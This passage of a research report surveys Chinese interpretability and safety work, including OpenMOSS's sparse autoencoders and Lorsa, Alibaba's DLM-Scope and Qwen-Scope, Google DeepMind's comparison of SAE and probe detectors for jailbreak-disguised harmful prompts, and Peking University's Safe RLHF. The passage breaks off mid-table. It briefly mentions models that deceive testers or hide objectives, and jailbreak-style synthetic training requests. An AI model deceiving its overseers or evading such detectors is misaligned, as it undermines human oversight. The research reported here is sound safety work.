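| Date | Work | Model studied | Size of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features |
| February 2025 | Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | About 32,000 features per SAE |
| April 2025 | Lorsa | Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B | About 6,000 and 32,000 attention units per layer |
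| August 2025 | Repair of dead features | Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 1 million features |
| April 2026 | Llama Scope 2 | Qwen3-1.7B | About 16,000 attention units per layer, with 64 active at a time |

Llama Scope R1, which appears on Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025), was built for a model that was only partly Chinese. DeepSeek had made the model by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Llama Scope 2 was built for a fully Chinese model, Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained itself.

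OpenMOSS also publishes *Llamascopium*, the software it uses to train its SAEs. It can spread the work over many processors, supports more than half a dozen kinds of dictionary and displays the features in a web browser. Its developers credit SAELens, an earlier open-source project, with inspiring the design, and the software relies heavily on TransformerLens, a Western library for inspecting language models. The developers added support for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese laboratory can train SAEs without Nvidia hardware.

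#### Why so many features were useless

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. They report that 87% of the features were dead in a million-feature sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the output of an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the computing power went into features that explained nothing.

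They found the likely cause in the shape of the data. If every fly in a room is walking on the same tabletop, two directions are enough to describe where they all are, although the room has three. Attention outputs are a little like that. To measure the effect, the researchers used a quantity called effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread of the activations. The effective rank would be 4,096 if all 4,096 directions in Llama's activations had equal shares, and 1 if a single direction accounted for all the spread. It was around 60% of the maximum for attention outputs, and about 90% for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. The researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

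An SAE's features normally start out pointing in random directions, so many of them point largely into the empty part of the space. Starting every feature inside the part that the activations occupy, and using an optimiser suited to sparse updates, cut the share of dead features in the million-feature SAE from 87% to below 1%.

This efficiency research lets other groups train larger dictionaries with less waste, and the new SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately. But a live feature may still mean nothing to a person, so the number of live features does not measure how much people understand about the model.

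#### Taking attention apart

Attention was the harder problem. Each attention step has several heads, and each head selects which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Some heads have an obvious function. For example, one kind helps the model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text. Most heads have no such clear function, perhaps because a single head has many functions and shares each of them with many other heads.

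He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate the jobs. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention step with a much larger set of simple units and trains them to reproduce its output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and its Lorsa has about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active for each token. A unit can write in only one direction, so a single number describes how strongly it acts on token i:

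zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the unit's attention weight on token j, and vⱼ is the value it takes from that token. The sum has one term for each token up to and including i, so a researcher can see which words made the unit active.

In one result on arithmetic, three units in Llama-3.1-8B retrieve the first number when the model reads "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other units do the same for 62. None of the six encodes 36 or 62 by itself, which helps explain why researchers who looked for a single place that represents "36" could easily miss how the model encodes it.

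He and colleagues also asked a language model to describe Lorsa units and SAE features, and scored how well the descriptions matched their behavior. Lorsa scored better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no statistically significant difference in the other 15. So its units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, at least in Pythia-160M, the very small model used for this test. However, a Lorsa layer in Llama-3.1-8B has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it imitates.

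Researchers at Anthropic had already described the idea that attention heads share functions, but OpenMOSS was early in trying to separate those functions in real attention layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) had introduced a way to follow a model's computation from one feature to the next. The method replaced the feed-forward steps with transcoders, networks that resemble SAEs but predict a step's output from its input. It explained what happened at each word better than how information moved between words. OpenMOSS published Lorsa in April 2025. Three months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's own method for attention.

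In February 2026 OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both kinds of step at once, and called the result a complete replacement model. A public version followed in April with Llama Scope 2, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* (2026). Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the features of many models. Its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* (2026) lets visitors type a prompt and get a diagram of the computation in Qwen3-1.7B, with triangles for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows which features made that unit attend from one word to another.

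That extends the American method, and anyone can try it. But the diagram describes the replacement model, so it explains Qwen only to the extent that the replacement computes its answers the same way Qwen does. Qwen3-1.7B is also much smaller than the models Chinese companies sell, with well under a hundredth of the parameters of the largest ones.

#### Watching concepts form

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training, because the finished model alone doesn't show how training produced it. The method uses a crosscoder, a tool related to the SAE that learns one dictionary of features for all the copies. A feature that is absent from the early copies and strong in the later ones must have formed in between.

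Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones formed later. The results fitted earlier evidence that transformers learn in two stages, which the researchers call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. In the first, a model picks up simple regularities, such as which words are common. The researchers also traced how the developing features affected the model's performance on tasks.

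Most of the OpenMOSS work aims at scientific understanding, though the work on repairing dead features aims to improve efficiency. The group's dictionaries might help a safety researcher learn why a model deceives its testers, but OpenMOSS evaluated them mainly on how accurately they reconstruct activations and how easy they are to interpret. These are sensible first measures, but they don't show whether the dictionaries can detect a dangerous model.

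### Shanghai AI Laboratory and work on safety

Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in the pre-training study. If a lab knew when a useful or harmful concept forms during training, it could in principle adjust its own models' training data at that point, though the study doesn't test this.

The laboratory's other recent work is closer to safety. In March 2026 it published *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, which AI Safety in China included in a selection of technical safety papers. The selection also includes *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, from Peking University and partners. Both titles link a model's internals to a safety problem, unlike the titles of EasyEdit and Llama Scope.

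The topic of the Peking University work has practical value in China, where developers release so many open-weight models. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it only wants a better legal or medical assistant. A developer might be able to restore the original safety training with little effort if it survives somewhere in the weights, but would have to repeat it if fine-tuning erased it.

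### What the state pays for

Chinese officials have encouraged interpretability research in general terms. In 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi named better interpretability and predictability as part of ensuring AI safety, alongside human control and risk assessment. But the money has come from ordinary science funding, which is not necessarily meant for safety.

*EasyEdit*, which presents a toolkit for correcting facts in language models, acknowledges grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research. It also acknowledges funds from Tencent, although none of the listed authors worked there. The foundation has a major research plan on explainable and general-purpose AI methods, which covers the theory of deep learning, new methods and their use in scientific fields. "Explainable" can therefore mean a proof about why neural networks learn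 or a model that a chemist can check, as well as an SAE.

Most public support for interpretability research probably doesn't come from grants specifically for it. Fudan and Zhejiang are public universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, so the state pays many of the researchers and buys much of their equipment, whatever they choose to study. This makes state spending on interpretability difficult to estimate. It also lets academics study questions that a company might find hard to justify, such as how a model adds 36 and 62.

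### An Alibaba paper on a different kind of language model

Companies have had little involvement in these lines of work. EasyEdit, Lorsa and the paper on dead features list only universities and research institutes as affiliations. *AI Safety in China*'s selection includes papers with authors from ByteDance and Tencent, but one is about testing models in scientific fields and the other is about risks during training. The selection is too short to show how much interpretability research those companies do.

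*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case. Three of its six authors, including the corresponding author, Difan Zou, are at the University of Hong Kong. Two are at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and the first author, Xu Wang, belongs to both. One of the Alibaba researchers, Baosong Yang, also co-wrote the Qwen2.5 technical report, so the project had a direct link to the people who build Alibaba's main models.

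The researchers studied diffusion language models. An ordinary chatbot writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. It predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some predictions, blanks out the others and repeats until the text is complete. Because some positions contain words while others are still blank, training an SAE on such a model raises a new question about which positions to use. The researchers trained one version on the visible positions and another on the blank ones.

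They trained SAEs on two open diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, at six depths in each, with about 16,000 features per SAE. For comparison, they trained matching SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which generate text from left to right.

The first result was that replacing activations in the early layers of the diffusion models with an SAE's imperfect copy slightly improved the models' predictions when the SAE used few features. Such a replacement normally makes predictions worse. Perhaps the SAE removed some noise, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

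Next, the researchers steered the models with single features at every round of guessing. They measured how much more the text was about the feature's concept, and whether it stayed fluent. The overall score was

S = C + 0.3P

where C is the gain in the concept and P is the relative improvement in fluency, which is negative if the text gets worse. These are the scores for Dream and for Qwen at the same depths:

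| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B, SAE trained on visible positions | Dream-7B, SAE trained on blank positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream was easier to steer than Qwen at five of the six depths, and by a wide margin at the deepest. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that the advantage in deep layers is typically two to ten times. It was smaller at layer 23, and at layer 27 the ratio is meaningless because Qwen's score is below zero. The procedure also favored Dream, because a diffusion model can be steered at the same positions over repeated rounds, while a left-to-right model can't revise a word once it has written it.

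The researchers also compared three orders in which Dream can fill in its blanks, using 800 school mathematics problems. Dream solved 8% of the problems when it filled in the blanks at random, and 56% or 59% when it began with the tokens it was most confident about, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. In the two successful orders, the features of a blank position shifted early and then settled, while those in deep layers kept changing even after the token was fixed. The researchers suggest that such patterns could help developers design better orders. The idea is reasonable to test, but three orders are too few to establish what makes an order good.

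Their last experiment has the most practical use. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, and training new SAEs for each version would be costly. SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the assistant version at every depth except the deepest, layer 27. A company could therefore reuse most of its SAEs from one version to the next, but would have to train new ones for the layer that further training changes most.

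*DLM-Scope* uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to understand and control diffusion language models, a new type of model. It barely addresses safety, and its experiments don't test harmful requests. The paper is evidence that company researchers have taken up interpretability in published research, but the experiments don't show that Alibaba used the SAEs to train a product, and neither of the diffusion models belongs to the Qwen family that Alibaba sells. Alibaba's Qwen team went further with Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for its own models.

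## How did Alibaba's Qwen team turn interpretability into a development tool?

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026 and published the paper *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in May. Until then, researchers had mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to inspect finished models. The Qwen team wanted to use them during model development, and tried them for steering, classifying toxic text, comparing benchmarks, writing safety data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xu Wang and Baosong Yang, who had worked on DLM-Scope, were among the six core contributors.

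### The dictionaries

Qwen-Scope has two sets of SAEs for each of seven models, 14 in all, and each set has one SAE for every layer.

| Model | Layers | Features per SAE | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
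| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. All seven are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is an assistant.

Every SAE works on the residual stream. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = W_enc x + b_enc

a = TopK(f)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

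The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature a score, and the top-k rule, which Llama Scope also used, keeps only the k highest. The decoder, W_dec, then rebuilds the vector. Each of its columns is one feature's direction, d. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because the top-k rule fixes the number of active features, the SAE needs no separate penalty for using too many. The Qwen team added a small loss term to reduce dead features, and reports that almost none remained in most of the SAEs.

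For Qwen3.5-27B, x has 5,120 numbers, f has 81,920, and at most 50 of the numbers in a are nonzero. Qwen's model card gives the whole calculation in a few lines of code. Each SAE for this model has about 840 million parameters, so a full set for its 64 layers has about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself.

According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pre-training data. Other researchers can't repeat the training exactly because that data is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative set of SAEs, trained on public text, for the assistant versions of Qwen3.

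A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the features are the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Features can also be tested on practical tasks, since a feature may be useful even if it doesn't exactly match one of the model's concepts.

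### Steering out unwanted Chinese

Qwen-Scope steers a model by adding a feature's direction, d, to the residual stream vector h, with a negative α to suppress the feature:

h' = h + αd

A developer first has to find the right feature. They can run the model on texts that have a property and texts that lack it, then look for the features whose average activity differs most. They can also collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common, a method that scales to whole dictionaries of features.

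In the team's main example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English question. The researchers ranked the features by activity on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In another example, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style.

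These examples show that steering can work, but not how often it does or what else it changes. A user could also just ask for classical Chinese. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares several steering methods with prompting and finds that stronger steering generally has larger side effects. Some methods that beat prompting on standard tests lose that advantage when side effects are also counted. However, developers can adjust the strength of steering, which is harder to do with a written instruction.

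### A toxicity classifier made of features

The toxicity experiment has numbers behind it. The researchers took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages and used 4,000 to choose features and 1,000 to test them, with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts. They counted a feature as firing on a text if it was active on any token, and scored it as follows:

score = share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of clean texts on which it fires

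A feature that fires on 1,800 of 2,000 toxic texts and 100 of 2,000 clean ones scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The researchers chose up to ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer. The classifier flags a text if any of them fires.

They measured the results with F1, which counts both missed toxic texts and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × toxic texts caught / (2 × toxic texts caught + false alarms + toxic texts missed)

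If the feature in the example did equally well on the test texts, it would catch 450 of the 500 toxic ones and wrongly flag 25 of the 500 clean ones. Its F1 would be 900/975, or about 0.92. The best English classifiers scored above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a few features helped little. An extra feature can catch more toxic texts but also add false alarms.

The 0.90 figure is for whichever layer did best on the test texts, so it slightly overstates what a developer would get in practice, when the layer has to be chosen beforehand. This is not a serious problem, because the team found that the layer with the highest-scoring feature was usually the best one or close to it.

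Features chosen on English texts also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. A developer working in Chinese would therefore do better to choose features again using Chinese texts. That might not take many texts, because the classifiers kept about 99% of their performance on average across the 13 languages when the team chose features using only 10% of the data.

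The team did not compare its classifier with a linear probe, the obvious alternative. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can learn from the same labelled texts and doesn't need an SAE. For Qwen3-8B it would have about 4,100 parameters, while the SAE for one layer has more than 500 million. The Qwen team presents its method as needing no extra training, which is true only once somebody has trained the SAE.

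#### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did make this comparison for a different task, detecting prompts in which a user intends harm, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with unseen jailbreaks. The model was the assistant version of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

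They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature did much worse. About 20 features combined were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few clear concepts to generalise better than a probe that could use anything in the activations.

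The SAEs lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's rebuilt vectors instead of the originals, its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single features and the probe. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

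*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many classification datasets. According to a blog post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they found stronger baselines.

Google's and Alibaba's results are compatible. Toxic writing often contains insults or threats that a single feature could plausibly detect, while harmful intent can be hidden in a polite request. Alibaba also tested the English classifier on texts from the same collection, which is easier than detecting new jailbreaks. A score of 0.90 shows the features carry useful information about toxicity, but a linear probe might well do better.

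SAEs do have one advantage here, because they let a developer see which feature caused a flag and at which word. Smith and colleagues used this to find a fault in their own data, where only the harmless examples contained questions. A classifier trained on that data could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that the text was harmless. Even so, Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults about as well with simpler methods.

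### Comparing benchmarks without running them

Developers test many versions of a model during training, and running every benchmark on each one takes a lot of compute. To find out which questions and benchmarks it could drop, the Qwen team treated the features active on a question's last token as a rough description of the abilities the question requires.

A benchmark is redundant, on this view, if a few of its questions already activate most of its features. Let c_n be the average share of a benchmark's features that n randomly chosen questions activate. Then

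redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / number of different features

where N is the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has four questions that all activate the same ten features. Any one of them covers everything, so the redundancy is 4/10 = 0.4. If each question activated ten features of its own, the benchmark would have 40 features and a redundancy of (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/40, or about 0.06.

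The researchers compared this measure with a direct one, which tested how well small samples of a benchmark's questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of 26 models. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. The 26 models were all partly trained versions with different amounts or mixtures of data, so the result is more relevant to a developer choosing between its own training runs than to a comparison of Qwen with its rivals.

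The team also measured how much pairs of benchmarks overlap. About 63% of the features in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appear in MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 10% of MATH's features appear in GSM8K. The researchers suggest that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K.

"Safely" is a little strong, because 37% of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH. The team did find that benchmarks with more overlap tend to rank models more similarly. Across 28 pairs, the correlation was 0.68, or 0.76 after the team allowed for better models doing better on almost everything. The relationship is useful but far from exact. The team also didn't try simpler measures, such as the similarity of the questions' wording, so it is unclear whether finding this relationship requires an SAE.

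The Qwen team recommends the redundancy measure only for ranking models with less testing, but safety tests are often meant to find rare failures. A thousand similar requests for help with a cyberattack may be redundant for ranking, but if a model complies with one in 500, a small sample could easily miss those failures.

### Writing safety data for missing features

For safety training, the team used the SAE to look for gaps in its examples. The reasoning was that a model may have learned a harmful concept in pre-training without learning to refuse requests that involve it. The method has five steps:

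1. A language model reads a description of each feature and judges how relevant it is to safety training.
2. The developer runs the existing safety data through the SAE and lists the relevant features that never fire.
3. A language model writes a direct request for each missing feature, and then versions disguised as jailbreaks.
4. A language model writes a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is not.
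5. The developer keeps only the examples that activate the intended feature.

For example, if one missing feature represented tampering with medical records, the new data might include a request to alter a patient's file and a harmless question about correcting a mistake in one.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of ordinary or randomly generated safety examples did. But the last step nearly guarantees this, because it throws out any example that misses its target. How a model behaves after training on the new examples matters more.

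The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples and various amounts of safety data. They then gave it harmful and harmless requests, with these results in per cent:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
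| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 for missing features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The new examples raised it by six points compared with 8,000 real ones. All the gain came from fewer wrongful refusals. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, at 24% instead of 22%, although a difference that small may be due to chance.

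The method therefore made the model more helpful without making it much less safe. This is especially valuable in China, where a chatbot can fail its filing assessment by refusing too many acceptable questions. But the pipeline seems designed to make the model refuse harmful requests that ordinary data misses, which is a different benefit.

Alibaba Cloud's announcement claimed that the method makes training data "approximately 15 times" more efficient. The figure appears to come from comparing the 8,000 examples in the last row with the 120,000 that gave similar accuracy. The ratio is correct, but one comparison can't establish a general rate. The result depends heavily on which row one chooses, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of real data, and 40,000 examples did worse than 8,000.

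The comparison with random synthetic data is better evidence, because it holds the amount of safety data constant and still shows a gain of 5.75 points. The team also got very similar results when it wrote the examples with Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Fine-tuning against language mixing

Steering can remove unwanted Chinese from an answer, but someone has to apply it every time the model runs. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) changed the model itself instead. The paper came out in July 2025, nine months before Qwen-Scope, and the Qwen team later included the method in its own report.

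They first looked at the tokens just before a model switches languages and found that the Chinese feature's score rose, on average, before any Chinese appeared. When they subtracted the feature's direction just before the switch, the model switched less often. Subtracting an English feature had little effect. The Chinese feature therefore probably helps cause the switch and is not merely a reaction to Chinese text.

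Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers but doesn't directly penalise it for drifting towards Chinese. The researchers added a penalty. For each token of training text in another language, they compute

penalty = sum over the Chinese features of max(0, f − α)

where f is the feature's score before the SAE discards low scores, and α is its usual value in that language. The total loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average penalty

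and λ sets how much the penalty matters.

Suppose a Chinese feature usually scores −2 in English text. If it rises to 1.5 in an English sentence, the penalty is 3.5. If it falls to −3, there is no penalty. A threshold of zero would miss a rise from −2 to −0.5, and it worked less well in most of the researchers' tests.

They tested the method on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, here rewarded the model for staying in the right language. The other method penalised the model for giving a high probability to tokens of the unwanted language. The table shows the percentage of the two Qwen models' answers that contained the wrong language after training on the larger of two training sets.

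| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRPO | With token penalty | With SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

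Across all five models, the SAE penalty cut language mixing by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. Its effects on other abilities were mostly small, some positive and some negative. In one set of tests, Qwen3-8B gained 2.4 points on programming and lost 2.9 on a test of common sense.

The SAE penalty is the most convincing of Qwen-Scope's applications because the researchers compared it with alternatives and it usually did better. It helped least on Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two Qwen models, where Alibaba probably needs it most. There it reduced unwanted Chinese from 0.96% to 0.66% of answers, while both alternatives reached 0.70%. For a service that gives a million answers a day, the SAE penalty would prevent about 3,000 faulty ones, only 400 more than the simpler token penalty.

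The researchers also didn't test a language direction found without an SAE, such as the average difference between activations on Chinese and English text. If such a direction worked equally well, developers could get the same benefit without training an SAE.

### Teaching a model to stop repeating itself

Sometimes a model gets stuck repeating the same words until it reaches its length limit. To find the features involved, the Qwen team looked for ones that were much more active at a token's last appearance in such an answer than at its first. Amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers prone to it.

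The same features were also active when repetition was appropriate, such as when a user asked the model to restate a question. A penalty like the one for Chinese might therefore damage useful behaviour. The team turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers first tried to steer the model towards better answers. This didn't work well, because steering couldn't supply the correct reasoning that difficult problems need and could make the text less fluent. They then used steering to produce bad answers on purpose. Poor fluency does no harm in these answers, since the model is learning to avoid them.

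Endless repetition is so rare that a small group of answers will almost never include an example. In the team's method, the model therefore writes all but one answer normally, and steering makes the last one repetitive. The training algorithm, called DAPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If seven answers in a group of eight are normal and each earn a reward of 1, while the eighth is repetitive and earns 0, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each normal answer then gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the repetitive one gets −2.65, which strongly discourages repetition. If all eight answers were normal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

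The team tried this on three Qwen3 models, checking their answers to about 10,000 other prompts. Repetition quickly fell to a very low level in all three, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The effects on other abilities were mixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 82.4% on multilingual mathematics, compared with 77.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% on following instructions, compared with 70.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

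The experiment is good evidence for adding rare failures to training, but weaker evidence for using an SAE to produce them. Software could make a repetitive answer by copying one sentence hundreds of times, and the team didn't test whether training on such answers would work equally well. Steering would be more clearly useful for failures that are hard to write by hand, such as subtle deception, if researchers could find reliable features for them.

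### How it compares with Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind had released a larger set of tools four months earlier, in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and related tools for all five sizes of the Gemma 3 model.

| | Qwen-Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 270 million to 27 billion |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Two | None |
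| Versions | Six base models, one assistant | Base and assistant versions of every model |
| Where the SAEs work | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs |
| Features kept | The k highest | All above a learned threshold |
| Largest dictionary | About 131,000 features | About 1 million |
| Tools for following computations | None | Transcoders and crosscoders |

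Gemma Scope 2's SAEs use JumpReLU, a rule that sets a feature to zero if its score is below that feature's own threshold. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. A complicated word can therefore activate more features than a simple one. McDougall and colleagues call the method a slight improvement on alternatives such as top-k.

Google also covered more of each model. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The sizes of Qwen-Scope's dictionaries imply a total of about 250 billion.

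The assistant versions matter because they are the ones people mostly use. According to Qwen's model card, SAEs trained on a base model are usually adequate for studying later versions. The DLM-Scope experiments partly supported this, except in the deepest layer. But Smith and colleagues found that SAEs were clearly better at detecting harmful intent when trained on chat data, so a safety team would have reason to prefer Google's approach.

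Google DeepMind and Alibaba also presented their tools differently. Google DeepMind's official announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), offered the suite to "the AI safety community", but its researchers wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that basic SAE research was still a lower priority for them. Alibaba was much more enthusiastic about SAEs but emphasised product quality and cheaper development. The Qwen team listed detecting deception and hidden objectives as a direction for future work.

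### Did Alibaba use these methods in its own products?

*Qwen-Scope* demonstrates these methods on real Qwen models, but it doesn't name any released model that Alibaba trained with them. The fine-tuning experiments started from base models and used public data, including Alpaca, a 2023 instruction dataset. For reinforcement learning, the team started from models it had prepared for the experiment.

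Two facts suggest that the methods may have gone further. Twelve of the paper's 18 contributors are also listed as authors of the Qwen3 technical report, so people who build Alibaba's models know the work well. Language mixing and endless repetition are also faults a company would want to fix in a commercial chatbot.

The existing evidence shows that the Qwen team has published research and released a tool, but not that Alibaba has used them in its own training. Outsiders couldn't easily tell from the weights, because a model trained with either method runs without an SAE and looks like any other Qwen model.

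## How do Chinese labs train and filter their models for safety?

Most of the safety methods that Chinese labs have documented change what a model is rewarded for, put a filter around it, or restrict what it can access during training. Unlike Qwen-Scope, they don't require anyone to look inside the model. Their effects are often easier to measure than those of interpretability tools, and there is direct evidence that labs have used some of them on their own models.

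### Peking University's separate score for harm

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model gives a single score for both usefulness and safety, a person comparing a useful but risky answer with a polite refusal has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, and two people may decide differently.

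In 2023 Ji and colleagues at Peking University published BeaverTails, a dataset of more than 330,000 question-answer pairs. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues, from the same university, built a training method on this separation in *Safe RLHF* (2023). A reward model gives each answer a score r for helpfulness, and a cost model gives it a score c for harm. The cost model learns from the comparisons and also from a yes-or-no label on each answer. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss for that label:

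loss = −ln σ(s × c)

Here s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the cost model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2, the loss is 0.13, but if it gives that answer a cost of −2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Comparisons alone could rank the answers but couldn't set the boundary between safe and unsafe.

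The chatbot is then trained to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm:

maximise the average of r, while keeping the average of c at or below d

To make this practical, the method combines the two scores, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains:

combined score = r − λ(c − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises when the average cost is above the limit d and falls when the average is below it. Another term keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

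Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and d is zero. The table shows the combined scores of three possible answers at different values of λ.

| Answer | r | c | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 6 |
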